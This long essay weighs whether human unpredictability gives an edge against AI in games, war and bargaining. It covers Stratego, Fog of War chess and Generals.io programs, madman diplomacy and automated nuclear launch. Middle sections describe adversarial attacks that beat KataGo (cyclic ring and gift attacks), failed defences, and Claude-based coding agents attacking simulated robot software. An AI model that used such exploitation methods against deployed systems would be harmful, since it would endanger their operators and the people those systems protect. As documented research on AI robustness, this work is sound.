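Aaronson asks whether physics could limit forecasts of people. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't be enough for the kind of freedom he has in mind. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the odds. If a person's choices depended only on such events, an enemy could in principle know the odds of each choice, just as an attacker can know the odds used by a guard who draws cards.

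Aaronson looks for something stronger, which he calls Knightian freedom, after the economist Frank Knight. Knight distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty to which no one can attach odds. Aaronson suggests that the universe may have begun with some physical facts of the second kind, called freebits. A freebit, perhaps the quantum state of a photon, might travel undisturbed until it reaches a brain and affects the outcome of a molecular event there. If the brain amplified that event enough to change whether a neuron fired, the freebit could affect a decision.

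The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any device that can exactly copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally disturbs it. If a decision depended on such a state, a predictor could not foresee it by scanning the brain and running a perfect copy. If, in addition, nothing about the past fixed the odds, even an ideal forecaster could not calculate a correct probability for the decision.

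Aaronson offers this as speculation and says he was unwise to set it out. One objection is that choices may not depend on such fine detail. If they depend on things like which neurons connect and how strongly, a scanner might be able to record everything relevant without copying any quantum states. Another objection is that it seems odd for freedom to depend on stray radiation from the early universe, since a person in a well-shielded room might then lose their freedom. A defender could answer that the brain already contains freebits when the person enters the room, but that makes the idea harder to test.

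The Bayesian objection matters more for strategy. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of confidence, so a forecaster who has to bet can always assign one, even without knowing any physical odds. If a general has retreated in eight of ten similar battles, an enemy who watched them can bet on another retreat, whether or not a true physical probability exists, and gains an advantage if such bets do better than chance.

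Freebits might not be unique to people. Aaronson considers the weather, which also amplifies tiny disturbances, and imagines an AI that uses a gerbil as its source of random numbers. If brains contain something unpredictable, a machine could perhaps use an animal's brain to become unpredictable too.

### What a strategist could use

A person can try to defy a forecast of how often they will do something, as well as a forecast of a single choice. Scriven notes that someone who learns that a predictor expects an action 70% of the time can take it 30% of the time instead. This may leave the person worse off. The guard with sites worth 3 and 1 could make a correct forecast wrong by covering each site half the time, but would lose twice as much once the attacker noticed.

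People lose the least by defying a forecast when their options are nearly equal, as with turning their head left or right. Many such choices don't matter, but some do, such as choosing between two equally good landing beaches when the enemy can defend only one. When one option is much better than the others, surprise is rarely valuable enough to satisfy Scriven's premise. An army that has food for one more day and only one road to its supplies will probably take that road, even if its commander wants to be unpredictable.

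Scriven's advice about adding options is more practical. He imagines the Soviet Union choosing whether to bomb New York or Los Angeles, when the United States has enough antimissile defences to protect one city, with a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. If the Soviet Union chooses at random and the United States guesses which city to defend, the chance of stopping the attack is 37.5%. Adding three more cities to the list cuts this to 15%. The attacker would sometimes hit a smaller target, but would be much harder to stop.

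Machines can do all of this too. Scriven says the wish to defy a forecast is "a simple matter to program", and *Self-Prediction* notes that a simple machine could be unpredictable for the same reason. A machine may be better at defying forecasts, since it can do more calculation before a deadline.

People may have one advantage here that doesn't depend on defiance. Nobody can run a general through the same crisis thousands of times and count the general's choices, and if Aaronson is right, nobody ever will. An enemy who steals a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can do this to the model with an imaginary crisis. If the model drew on a noise chip, the enemy couldn't predict its next choice but could still learn the odds of each choice, which are worth knowing whenever they differ from the equilibrium strategy. But keeping the weights secret gives a model much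 the same protection that a general has.

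## What happens when people play AI at bluffing and surprise

Contests between people and AI test human unpredictability more directly than forecasting studies do, because the people are trying to fool the machine. In recent bluffing games, the best human players have lost by wide margins. People have had more success with moves that a program hasn't learned to handle, but to find those moves they have needed to know the program well and often to search methodically.

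### Stratego

Programs overtook the best professionals at two-player poker in 2017, in a game where each player holds one of only 1,326 possible hands.

Stratego, a board wargame, has far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible configurations. The opponent can see where the pieces stand but learns what a piece is only when it fights. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag, and can bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were a strong one.

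People were still ahead at Stratego in 2023, when DeepMind's program DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced at the World Championship. Those players included Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stronger program called Ataraxos, which cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

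Ataraxos learned which moves to make through self-play. A neural network began by playing at random, then played 163 million games against itself and shifted probability towards the moves that led to wins. When information is hidden, self-play can cycle between strategies, like a program that learns to play rock, then paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. To prevent this, Sokota and colleagues penalised the network for straying from random play, heavily at first and more lightly later, and made its updates smaller as training went on. When they relaxed the penalty too fast, the network improved quickly but lost most of its randomness, which often made it easy to exploit.

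A second network guesses the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. It trained on the finished self-play games, which recorded every piece's identity.

During a real game, Ataraxos uses both networks to search. It draws many plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces and simulates each candidate move against them, looking up to 40 moves ahead. It averages the results, raises the probability of the moves that did well, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. Each move took about 1.26 seconds on one graphics processor.

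Niemeijer played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found in the second game would still be there in the twentieth, and he had time to prepare between games. He earned $100 for each win on top of a $1,000 fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two had been equally good and the games independent, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 3,900 matches. The games weren't really independent, mainly because Niemeijer could learn from them, which should have helped him. Another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, called this a large handicap for the program.

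Sokota and colleagues also built a version for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side and rewards bluffing and risk-taking more than standard Stratego does. Niemeijer is the top-ranked player there too. He first played 50 games against the program with its search switched off and lost 26 to 21, with 3 draws. He then played 50 more with the search on and lost 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although by then he had learned a good deal about how the program arranged its pieces.

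### Calling a bluff without reading the bluffer

Many people imagine that a machine wins at bluffing by seeing through its opponent. A simple poker hand shows why it doesn't have to.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot and Bob bets another $100, either because he has the winning hand or as a bluff. Alice can fold, or she can pay $100 to see his cards. If she pays with probability c, a bluff earns Bob an average of

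$$100(1-c) - 100c = 100 - 200c$$

dollars. When c is one half, this comes to zero, which is what he would get by giving up the hand. Bob might bluff constantly, or only when he is angry. Alice doesn't need to know, because his bluffs gain him nothing on average. She could win more from a habitual bluffer by paying more often, but he might notice and start betting only on good hands.

Roughly speaking, Ataraxos values each move as if both sides will keep playing the way its own network plays, whoever the opponent is. Because it has no model of Niemeijer, it made no forecast of him that his moods and hunches could break, though they could change how well he played.

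The program has to guess at hidden pieces, but it plays only somewhat worse when its guesses are crude. Sokota and colleagues replaced the guessing network with a simple rule that assumes the opponent plays at random. The program's rating fell by about 70 points, which corresponds to losing 60–40 to the full version, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

In another test, they let the search choose whatever looked best against the style of play it had assumed, without keeping it close to the network's original odds. The rating fell much further this time, by almost 500 points, to well below that of the program with no search. The search had tailored its moves to one assumed opponent and did badly against others. An AI that relies heavily on a forecast of its opponent's play does give an unpredictable person something to exploit, but the strongest version of Ataraxos avoids relying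 on one that heavily.

### Fog of War chess and Generals.io

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays the game. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with the information available to it, usually up to about a million, and picks a few hundred at random, without favouring those that a human opponent would be likely to choose. It then calculates an approximate equilibrium strategy for the game as it stands and moves accordingly.

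Obscuro played 20 games against the top-ranked player on chess.com's leaderboard, ten on each of two days, so the player had a night to study the first ten. Obscuro won 16 and lost 4. The time limit of three minutes a side, plus two seconds a move, may have favoured the computer, but it was the most popular limit among human players.

Obscuro became stronger when Zhang and Sandholm reduced its randomness. It chooses among at most three moves, and mixes them only when it calculates that doing so is safe. In a 1,000-game match, this version scored 70% against one that mixed more freely. The probabilities it calculates for each move are approximate, so some of the rarer moves are probably mistakes. Against an opponent that moved completely at random, and so was as unpredictable as possible, Obscuro won all 1,000 games.

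Generals.io resembles war more closely. Two players spread their armies across a grid, each seeing only their own territory and the squares next to it, and whoever captures the other's base wins. Both players move at once, every half second. A player can feint on one flank, or send an army through squares the opponent can't see to attack the base from behind. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a small network for a week on four graphics processors, using no human games.

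They then left the same version on the public ladder for two months, and anyone could study recordings of every game. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings. It won 189–67 against the player the community considers the best ever and 32–18 against another of the strongest, so the two players still won about a quarter and a third of their games, respectively. Some of the program's lead may come from stamina and attention, since a person has to make two decisions a second for several minutes.

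The Generals.io agent seems to infer what its opponent is hiding. One part of its network focuses on the area where the enemy base is likely to be. In self-play games, after the armies had met but before the base was visible, this part pointed to the right block of squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a blind guess. It could use clues such as the public totals of land and troops, and perhaps the lack of any attack from nearby. An opponent can't remove these clues by behaving strangely, because they come from the rules and the map.

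All these programs only approximate equilibrium, and the games are too big for anyone to calculate how much a perfect opponent could win from the programs. A serious weakness, like the one researchers found in a Go program, can easily go unnoticed in 20 or even 256 games.

### The ring that KataGo misjudged

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures an opponent's group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Both players see the whole board, so neither has anything to bluff about. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far better than any human professional.

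Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used the copy to predict KataGo's replies. It first played weak early versions of KataGo and moved up to stronger ones as it started winning.

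The adversary first found a weakness in how KataGo ended games. Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary could induce KataGo to pass too early, while KataGo was behind on points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

The website *Adversarial policies in Go* explains this cyclic attack. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary surrounds from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it keeps rating its position as winning, even for many moves after the ring can no longer be saved. The adversary then captures the whole ring.

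The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary played Go badly. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, shows Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the researchers, beating the cyclic adversary by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another.

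Kellin Pelrine, a much stronger player on the same team, studied the attack, learned to carry it out without a computer's help, and used it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs. The weakness is therefore simple enough for a person to understand and use, but a machine found this way of exploiting it by playing many games against a copy of its target.

### Three defences that failed

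In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of teaching a superhuman Go program to watch out for rings, which a child could learn to do.

KataGo's developer had already tried the obvious defense by starting a small share of the program's practice games, from December 2022, with rings on the board. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues let the adversary resume training against the new KataGo, it found other ring shapes that worked. They also found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

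They next ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the latest KataGo. After each round, KataGo could beat every attack it had already faced, but not the next one. The new rings looked almost the same to humans as the old ones.

Finally, Tseng and colleagues tried a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board and might therefore miss a large ring. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, but cyclic attacks beat this program too.

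| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
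| After nine rounds of the arms race | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

These researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions a move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from their organisation, FAR.AI, concludes that the December 2023 version had become harder to attack but that its defences were incomplete. That seems right. The defences made attackers work harder or accept a lower win rate, but none of them enabled KataGo to handle rings in general.

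Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only meets copies of itself may never face an opponent who builds such rings, so a wrong rule for judging them wouldn't lose it any games. If so, Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent may have similar weaknesses, because they also trained only against themselves. Neither has faced a published attack of this kind. Niemeijer had an incentive to look for a weakness over 20 games, but KataGo's adversary had far more practice.

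According to KataGo's training log, its developers released their first transformer models in July 2026 and began using them for self-play that August. The new models are stronger than all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues tested versions only up to May 2024, so their experiments don't show whether the current one has the same blind spot, but they give a reason to doubt that changing the network was enough to remove it.

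### Strange moves that worked because of what they hit

The Marines who crept up on DARPA's detector under a cardboard box used a similar approach to the Go adversary. Both learned about their target before trying to beat it.

Neither case supports the idea that people beat machines by being random or emotional. Pelrine won with a plan, which he had to follow closely. A player who placed stones in anger would almost never build the right kind of ring by accident, and would lose to KataGo.

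These wins do support the narrower claim that people can notice and use gaps in a machine's training. The Marines did this without any computer search, which counts in favour of human ingenuity. Their success is also good evidence against trusting a system just because it does well on average. But the advantage comes from a particular flaw, so it lasts only as long as the flaw does, and anyone who knows about the flaw can use it.

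### How long a flaw lasts, and who finds the next one

Some flaws that players find in an AI last only a day. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, recounts that the professionals who played the poker program Libratus occasionally found situations it handled badly. Its developers ran extra calculations on those situations overnight, so the players couldn't count on exploiting them the next day.

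The ring lasted much longer. KataGo's developer had been training against it for well over a year when Tseng and colleagues beat the May 2024 version. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other programs that the attack has beaten, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. This matters for security because, if similar systems share their flaws, an attacker could practise on one it built or bought. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo that they could query as often as they liked, and an enemy is unlikely to hand over a copy of its targeting software.

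Pelrine also reproduced the gift attack, against a version of KataGo that barely looked ahead. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that people find this attack difficult to learn and that it takes more precision as KataGo searches more. As developers fix the weaknesses that people can exploit by hand, the remaining ones may require a computer's accuracy to exploit.

Finding flaws by machine also takes less and less computing power. Training the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method called MADRID, which searches for situations where a trained agent goes wrong and doesn't need to train an opponent to find them.

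Language models can now do some of this work on real software. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) set coding agents built on Anthropic's Claude against each other for eight generations. In one study, five attackers tried to stop a simulated self-driving car from completing a 60-metre route, and in another they tried to stop a simulated humanoid robot from walking three metres. A defending agent repaired the software after each round. Some repairs held, but some attacks kept succeeding, and midway through the humanoid study the attackers began to target the new defences. Each study was run only once, so the results are weak evidence of which side usually wins. But machines did both the attacking and the repairing, and they completed each generation quickly, in sessions of an hour or less.

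Lopez's proposal that Australia should learn to break other countries' AI looks more sensible in this light than the usual argument from human unpredictability. An army that wants to confuse an enemy's detector would probably do best to have its own AI search for inputs that do this, with people suggesting where to look. But the enemy can run the same search on its own detector first and fix the weaknesses it finds.

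### When the machine is the surprising side

People expect their opponents to behave like people, so a program that has learned by itself can easily surprise them. Heron Systems' program won every round against an experienced fighter pilot in AlphaDogfight, a series of simulated air battles run by DARPA. Scharre explains that it often fired while the two aircraft were flying head-on at each other. Pilots' training rules ban that shot because the aircraft could collide. Nobody had programmed the tactic, and one pilot said such shots were almost impossible for a human.

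Here the human pilot was the one limited by habit. The program had no rule against head-on shots, and it was in no physical danger in a simulator. Other pilots can now prepare for a head-on attack, so it should surprise them less, but they still won't be able to match the program's aim.

Stratego players had similar trouble with Ataraxos. They told Sokota and colleagues that its opening arrangements were less predictably structured than human ones, and that its moves made its pieces hard to identify. It used some common bluffs sparingly but tried others that people consider too risky. It draws each arrangement at random and then flips it left to right half the time. A person could also decide whether to flip an arrangement by tossing a coin.

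In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points, because people no longer have a realistic chance on even terms. In the first game, KataGo's second move was one that people rarely play. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin estimated that the move lost KataGo about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless, and he lost the game.

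Shin won the next two games. The second began with one of the long standard sequences that AI programs have introduced to Go. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left fewer chances for complications. Later Shin broke with a plan to avoid fighting and cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two, a bold move that secured the lead. In the third game, Shin concentrated on territory and was never in much danger.

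Shin thinks boldness is a human strength. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Shin describing KataGo as "too perfect" because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This may be true of KataGo, but Stratego players found that Ataraxos fought harder than people do from a losing position. Accurate, well-known moves also contributed at least as much to Shin's wins as surprise did. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, credited ten years of training with AI and doubted that people could have won without it, even with three extra stones. Shin wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently on the same terms.

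### From board games to war

Obscuro could calculate ahead because it had the exact rules of its game, and it used Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, to evaluate positions. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent learned from a huge amount of realistic practice. The simulator for Ataraxos processed about ten million moves a second. Straka and colleagues checked their Generals.io simulator by replaying 10,000 real games, and it matched the official version on every square at every turn, a check that no one can do for a simulation of a war. Sokota and colleagues limit their method to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

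An air duel or a missile defence problem may come close, because physics sets most of the rules, but a campaign with allies, refugees and a wavering government does not. Such a campaign also has more than two sides, whose interests partly overlap, so even a perfect equilibrium player would lose the guarantee it has in Stratego.

AI can also cope badly when the rules change. OpenAI Five, a team of programs for the battle game Dota 2, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. But Scharre describes a match in which the audience picked a bad set of characters for it, and it kept using its usual tactics, which didn't suit them. Whenever the game's makers added new characters or maps, the researchers had to rework the model by hand. OpenAI Five dates from 2019 and could only play Dota 2. A current AI agent can read about a rule change and write new code in response, so it may adapt much better,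 though we can't infer that from a superhuman record in a fixed game.

War is therefore a better place than Stratego to look for blind spots, but they are harder to test there. The Marines who tried a box would only have lost a game if the robot had spotted them. Soldiers who think they have found a gap in an enemy's targeting system have to risk their lives on the first attempt. They may not know whether the enemy retrained the system the night before, and if the trick works, the enemy's engineers will have a recording of it.

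## Anger, recklessness and apparent madness as bargaining tools

A crisis between armed states isn't zero-sum like Stratego, because both sides lose if it ends in war. Each may still try to win by threatening to let that happen. A calm leader may struggle to make that threat believable, because carrying it out would do so much harm to their own side. An angry or reckless leader may therefore win concessions that a sensible one couldn't, which is one of the better arguments for human irrationality. But anger helps mainly by making a person's reaction easier to predict, and machines can make the same kind of threat.

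### Chicken

In the game of chicken, Alice and Bob drive straight at each other. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. The table gives Alice's result first and Bob's second.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alice drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will drive straight with probability p. On average she gets −p if she swerves and 1 − 11p if she doesn't, so she should swerve whenever p is more than one tenth. Bob therefore only has to convince her that there is more than a one in ten chance he will drive straight.

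In a game of chicken, the surest way to convince the other driver that you won't swerve is to make yourself unable to swerve. In the classic example, Bob throws his steering wheel out of the car. Once Alice sees this, she loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if she doesn't, so she swerves and Bob gains 1. If Alice already knows that Bob is too proud to swerve, he gets the same result without throwing out the wheel. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies the steering-wheel trick to nuclear threats.

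If Bob instead tosses a coin and Alice knows it, she will still swerve, but half the time he will swerve too, so he averages only 0.5. A stubborn driver earns twice as much, even though Alice knows exactly what he will do. In matching pennies, being that predictable would make him lose every round.

Stubbornness is also dangerous. If Alice throws out her steering wheel at the same moment as Bob, they crash. They may also crash if she doesn't notice that his is gone.

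### Threats that leave something to chance

A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over a small piece of territory will usually sound insincere. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the leader can instead raise the risk of a war that nobody chooses, by moving forces closer together or putting missiles on alert. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The enemy then has to decide how much risk to accept.

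Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, applied similar reasoning to madness in a 1959 lecture. According to *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019), Ellsberg described two kinds of mad blackmailer. One is so erratic that the victim thinks the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is perfectly consistent but wants unusual things, and may not mind a war. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's enemies might behave, not as advice.

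A little algebra shows when the erratic blackmailer succeeds. Let C be what the victim loses by giving in and W what it would lose in a war. Let p be the chance of war if the victim refuses, and r the chance of war if it gives in. Giving in is better when

$$(p - r)\,W > C$$

Suppose the victim loses C = 1 by giving in and W = 200 in a war. If refusing carries a 1% chance of war and giving in carries none, the victim loses 2 on average by refusing and only 1 by giving in, so it should give in. But an erratic blackmailer may attack anyway. If giving in still leaves a 0.8% chance of war, the average loss from giving in rises to 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, and the victim does better to refuse.

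The blackmailer's overall dangerousness therefore matters less than the difference between p and r. A person who lashes out at random raises both numbers. To get concessions, a blackmailer has to make the violence depend on what the victim does.

### Anger as a guarantee

In 1987 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that emotions can guarantee threats and promises that people would otherwise have no reason to keep. Robert Frank, another economist, developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of Frank's examples, a thief wants a briefcase worth $200. The owner could get it back by going to court, but would lose $300 in pay. A coolly rational owner would let the thief keep it, and a thief who knows this will steal it. If the thief knows that the owner would be furious and go to court despite the loss, he won't steal the briefcase, and the owner never loses the $300.

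Emotions can support promises in the same way. A business partner who would feel too guilty to cheat is a safer choice than one who would cheat whenever they would gain from it. Frank added that other people must be able to recognise the emotion and that it must be hard to fake, because otherwise cheats would imitate it.

Economists have studied costly anger with the ultimatum game. Alice proposes a way to split $10 with Bob. If he accepts, they split it that way, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. If Bob cared only about money, he would accept $1. But in many experiments, people have refused offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time, and most people in Alice's position offer much more than the minimum.

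Suppose Alice knows that Bob angrily refuses anything below $4. She will offer $4, which is $3 more than he would get if he accepted any offer. Bob's anger gets him the extra money only because Alice can predict what sets it off. If he instead refused half of all offers at random, a higher offer would be no more likely to succeed than a low one, so Alice would offer $1 and he would average 50 cents.

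Anger at unfair offers may be weaker when a machine makes them. In a small brain-imaging study, Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people refused unfair offers less often when they thought a computer had made them. The computer wasn't acting for anyone, though, and people might be much angrier at an AI bargaining on behalf of an enemy. A machine could also refuse unfair offers itself. With one line of code, it could reject every offer below $4, which would protect its share as well as temper protects a person's, provided the other side believed it would refuse.

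Some evidence suggests that unpredictable emotion can help. McManus cites a 2013 study by Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues, who found that negotiators won larger concessions by switching between anger and other emotions than by staying angry, apparently because the other side felt less in control. This is an exception to the pattern, but a negotiator in an experiment can't start a war after getting what he wants, so the opponent has little reason to fear being harmed even after conceding.

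### Nixon's madman strategy

President Richard Nixon named the best-known version of this tactic the "Madman Theory". His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled that Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe "I might do anything to stop the war". Aides were to let slip that Nixon was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon expected Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, to be in Paris begging for peace within two days.

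A madman strategy seeks concessions by appearing willing to act against one's own interest. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) models mathematically why a rational leader might try this. If each country knows that the other is rational, the model always ends in peace. If one country suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" who always acts aggressively, even a rational leader may gain by imitating that type. But an opponent who understands this has a reason to discount displays of rage.

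In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert for several weeks, and bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew towards the Soviet Union. He hoped to frighten Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam to make concessions. There is no good evidence that they did, and American troops kept fighting in Vietnam for another three years.

In *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020), Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge used cases like this one to argue that madman behaviour usually fails. The opponent may miss the message, as the Soviet leaders may have done. It may understand the message but think the leader is bluffing, which is a risk when the leader seems only a little mad. Or it may believe the leader really is mad and still refuse, because it can't trust a madman to stop after one concession.

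A leader who only pretends to be furious, as Nixon did, needs the enemy to misjudge him, so an AI that could predict individuals well would expose the bluff. But a leader who really would fight whatever the consequences wants the enemy to predict him correctly. For now, AI models of individuals, built from their answers to long questionnaires, can't predict which people will cooperate with a stranger, let alone which leaders will start a war.

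### Mad about one thing or mad about everything

McManus classifies apparent madness by type and scope. A leader may calculate rationally but want extreme things, or may act on impulse without weighing the consequences. Either type may be limited to one issue or extend to everything.

| How opponents see the leader | Example | Expected effect on bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme wants on one issue | Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Helpful |
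| Impulsive when provoked | Khrushchev over Berlin | Possibly helpful |
| Extreme wants on everything | Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush | Harmful |
| Impulsive at any time | Qaddafi against Reagan | Harmful |

In McManus's theory, the most useful kind of madness is also the most predictable. If a leader is certain to fight over one province but cares much less about anything else, the opponent knows that refusing means war and has little reason to fear further demands. An impulsive leader's response is harder to predict, so some opponents who would give in to avoid a certain war will risk refusing.

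McManus's example of success is Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. In September 1938 the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain complained that the fate of hundreds of millions of people depended on one man, "and he is half mad". After meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told the cabinet he had seen "no signs of insanity". British officials mostly thought that Hitler cared enough about uniting Germans to fight for it, and hoped that he wanted nothing more. Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland.

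The events that followed also fit the theory. In March 1939 Hitler occupied Prague, where few Germans lived. British leaders no longer believed that his demands had a limit, and by the end of the month they had promised to defend Poland.

The other cases are less persuasive. The United States and its allies kept their troops in West Berlin despite Khrushchev's ultimatums. Reagan bombed Libya, and Bush invaded Iraq and overthrew Saddam. Libya and Iraq were far weaker than the United States, which would have made them attractive targets whether or not their leaders seemed mad. McManus accepts that other factors affected all four outcomes and uses the cases only to see whether the theory is plausible.

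### Reputations for madness

McManus (2019) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, using news reports to measure how mad the world thought each leader was. McManus (2020) corrected a coding error in that study and recalculated the results, which are used here.

The clearest finding is that a strong reputation for madness went with weaker deterrence. In 62,384 yearly pairings of leaders, other states were more likely to start a military dispute with a leader who had such a reputation. Leaders with a slight reputation were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as those with none. The link with strong reputations held in nearly every check McManus ran. The reputation may not have caused the disputes, because aggressive leaders both make enemies and get called mad, though McManus accounted for how many disputes each leader had recently started.

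McManus also examined 759 cases in which one leader had already threatened or used force. The target was more likely to respond in kind if that leader had a strong reputation for madness. This result is shakier because only about 14 of the 759 cases involved such a leader, and the effect disappeared when McManus measured reputations over five or ten years instead of one. An earlier analysis on a London School of Economics blog suggested that "really mad" leaders could get away with some provocations, but seldom changed the situation in their country's favour.

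Leaders with only a slight reputation for madness did seem to benefit when their country held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power. Their targets were less likely to hit back. This is the best statistical support for the idea that apparent irrationality can help an underdog, such as the outspent Australia Lopez worries about. It fits the formula above, because a weak country that gets what it wants is less able to make further demands.

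In the talk *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2025) finds that apparent madness makes threats more believable but makes promises of peace less believable, especially when a leader has a very strong reputation for madness.

### Recent attempts

Donald Trump has used the strategy more openly than any other recent American leader. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* recounts a 2017 conversation about trade with South Korea. Trump's trade representative offered to tell the Koreans they had 30 days to make concessions. Trump reportedly told him to say instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute".

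In the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory*, a writer who has published a book on the strategy argues that it has produced results, including a new North American trade agreement and higher military spending by NATO members. Those changes are real, but America's size also gave it a lot of leverage, and we can't rerun the negotiations with a calmer president to see whether the strategy made the difference.

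The record with adversaries looks weaker. In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, then agreed to lower them temporarily to 30% without first getting any specific concession. In 2026 he issued an ultimatum to Iran. All Rise News noted that after the two sides reached an agreement, he called Iran's ten-point plan a "workable basis on which to negotiate", although Iran had made the same demands before the ultimatum. Both episodes had many causes, so neither is a clean test, but they show how hard it is to keep appearing reckless when doing so hurts one's own side.

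### Voters and allies

A leader's reputation for madness also reaches people the leader doesn't want to frighten. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and found that such a reputation gave limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, which is more than most earlier research had found. But the experiments also showed significant drawbacks at home that could cancel those advantages.

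Seeming mad can cost a leader support at home, which can weaken the threat. Responsible Statecraft explains that voters disapprove of such a leader because they value competence. Foreign governments can see this, and may doubt that the leader has enough support to carry out a threat that would also hurt the leader's own country. After Trump announced sweeping tariffs in 2025, the reaction from the public and business pushed him to suspend many of them for 90 days before he had struck any deals. Nixon avoided this problem by keeping his strategy secret from the American public, and remarked in 1973 that the country's political system throws madmen out.

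Evidence on allies is thinner and more mixed. The European Union and Israel offered to lower trade barriers after the 2025 tariffs, so threatening allies can win concessions. But an alliance is a promise to fight for another country, and that promise has little value if nobody can tell whether the leader will keep it. Allies who lose confidence may arm themselves, make their own deals with the enemy or share less intelligence. This damage could take years to appear, while trade concessions are reported immediately.

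### Leaving the launch to a computer

A country can also commit itself to a threat by giving control to a machine. A computer has no fear of death, and unless someone programs it to take the consequences into account, it will carry out a threat that no sane person would. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partial version of this called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it couldn't contact the leadership, it would pass authority to launch to a junior officer in a bunker.

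Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO fights back with missiles or aircraft. In one version a person controls the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically when it detects a NATO attack.

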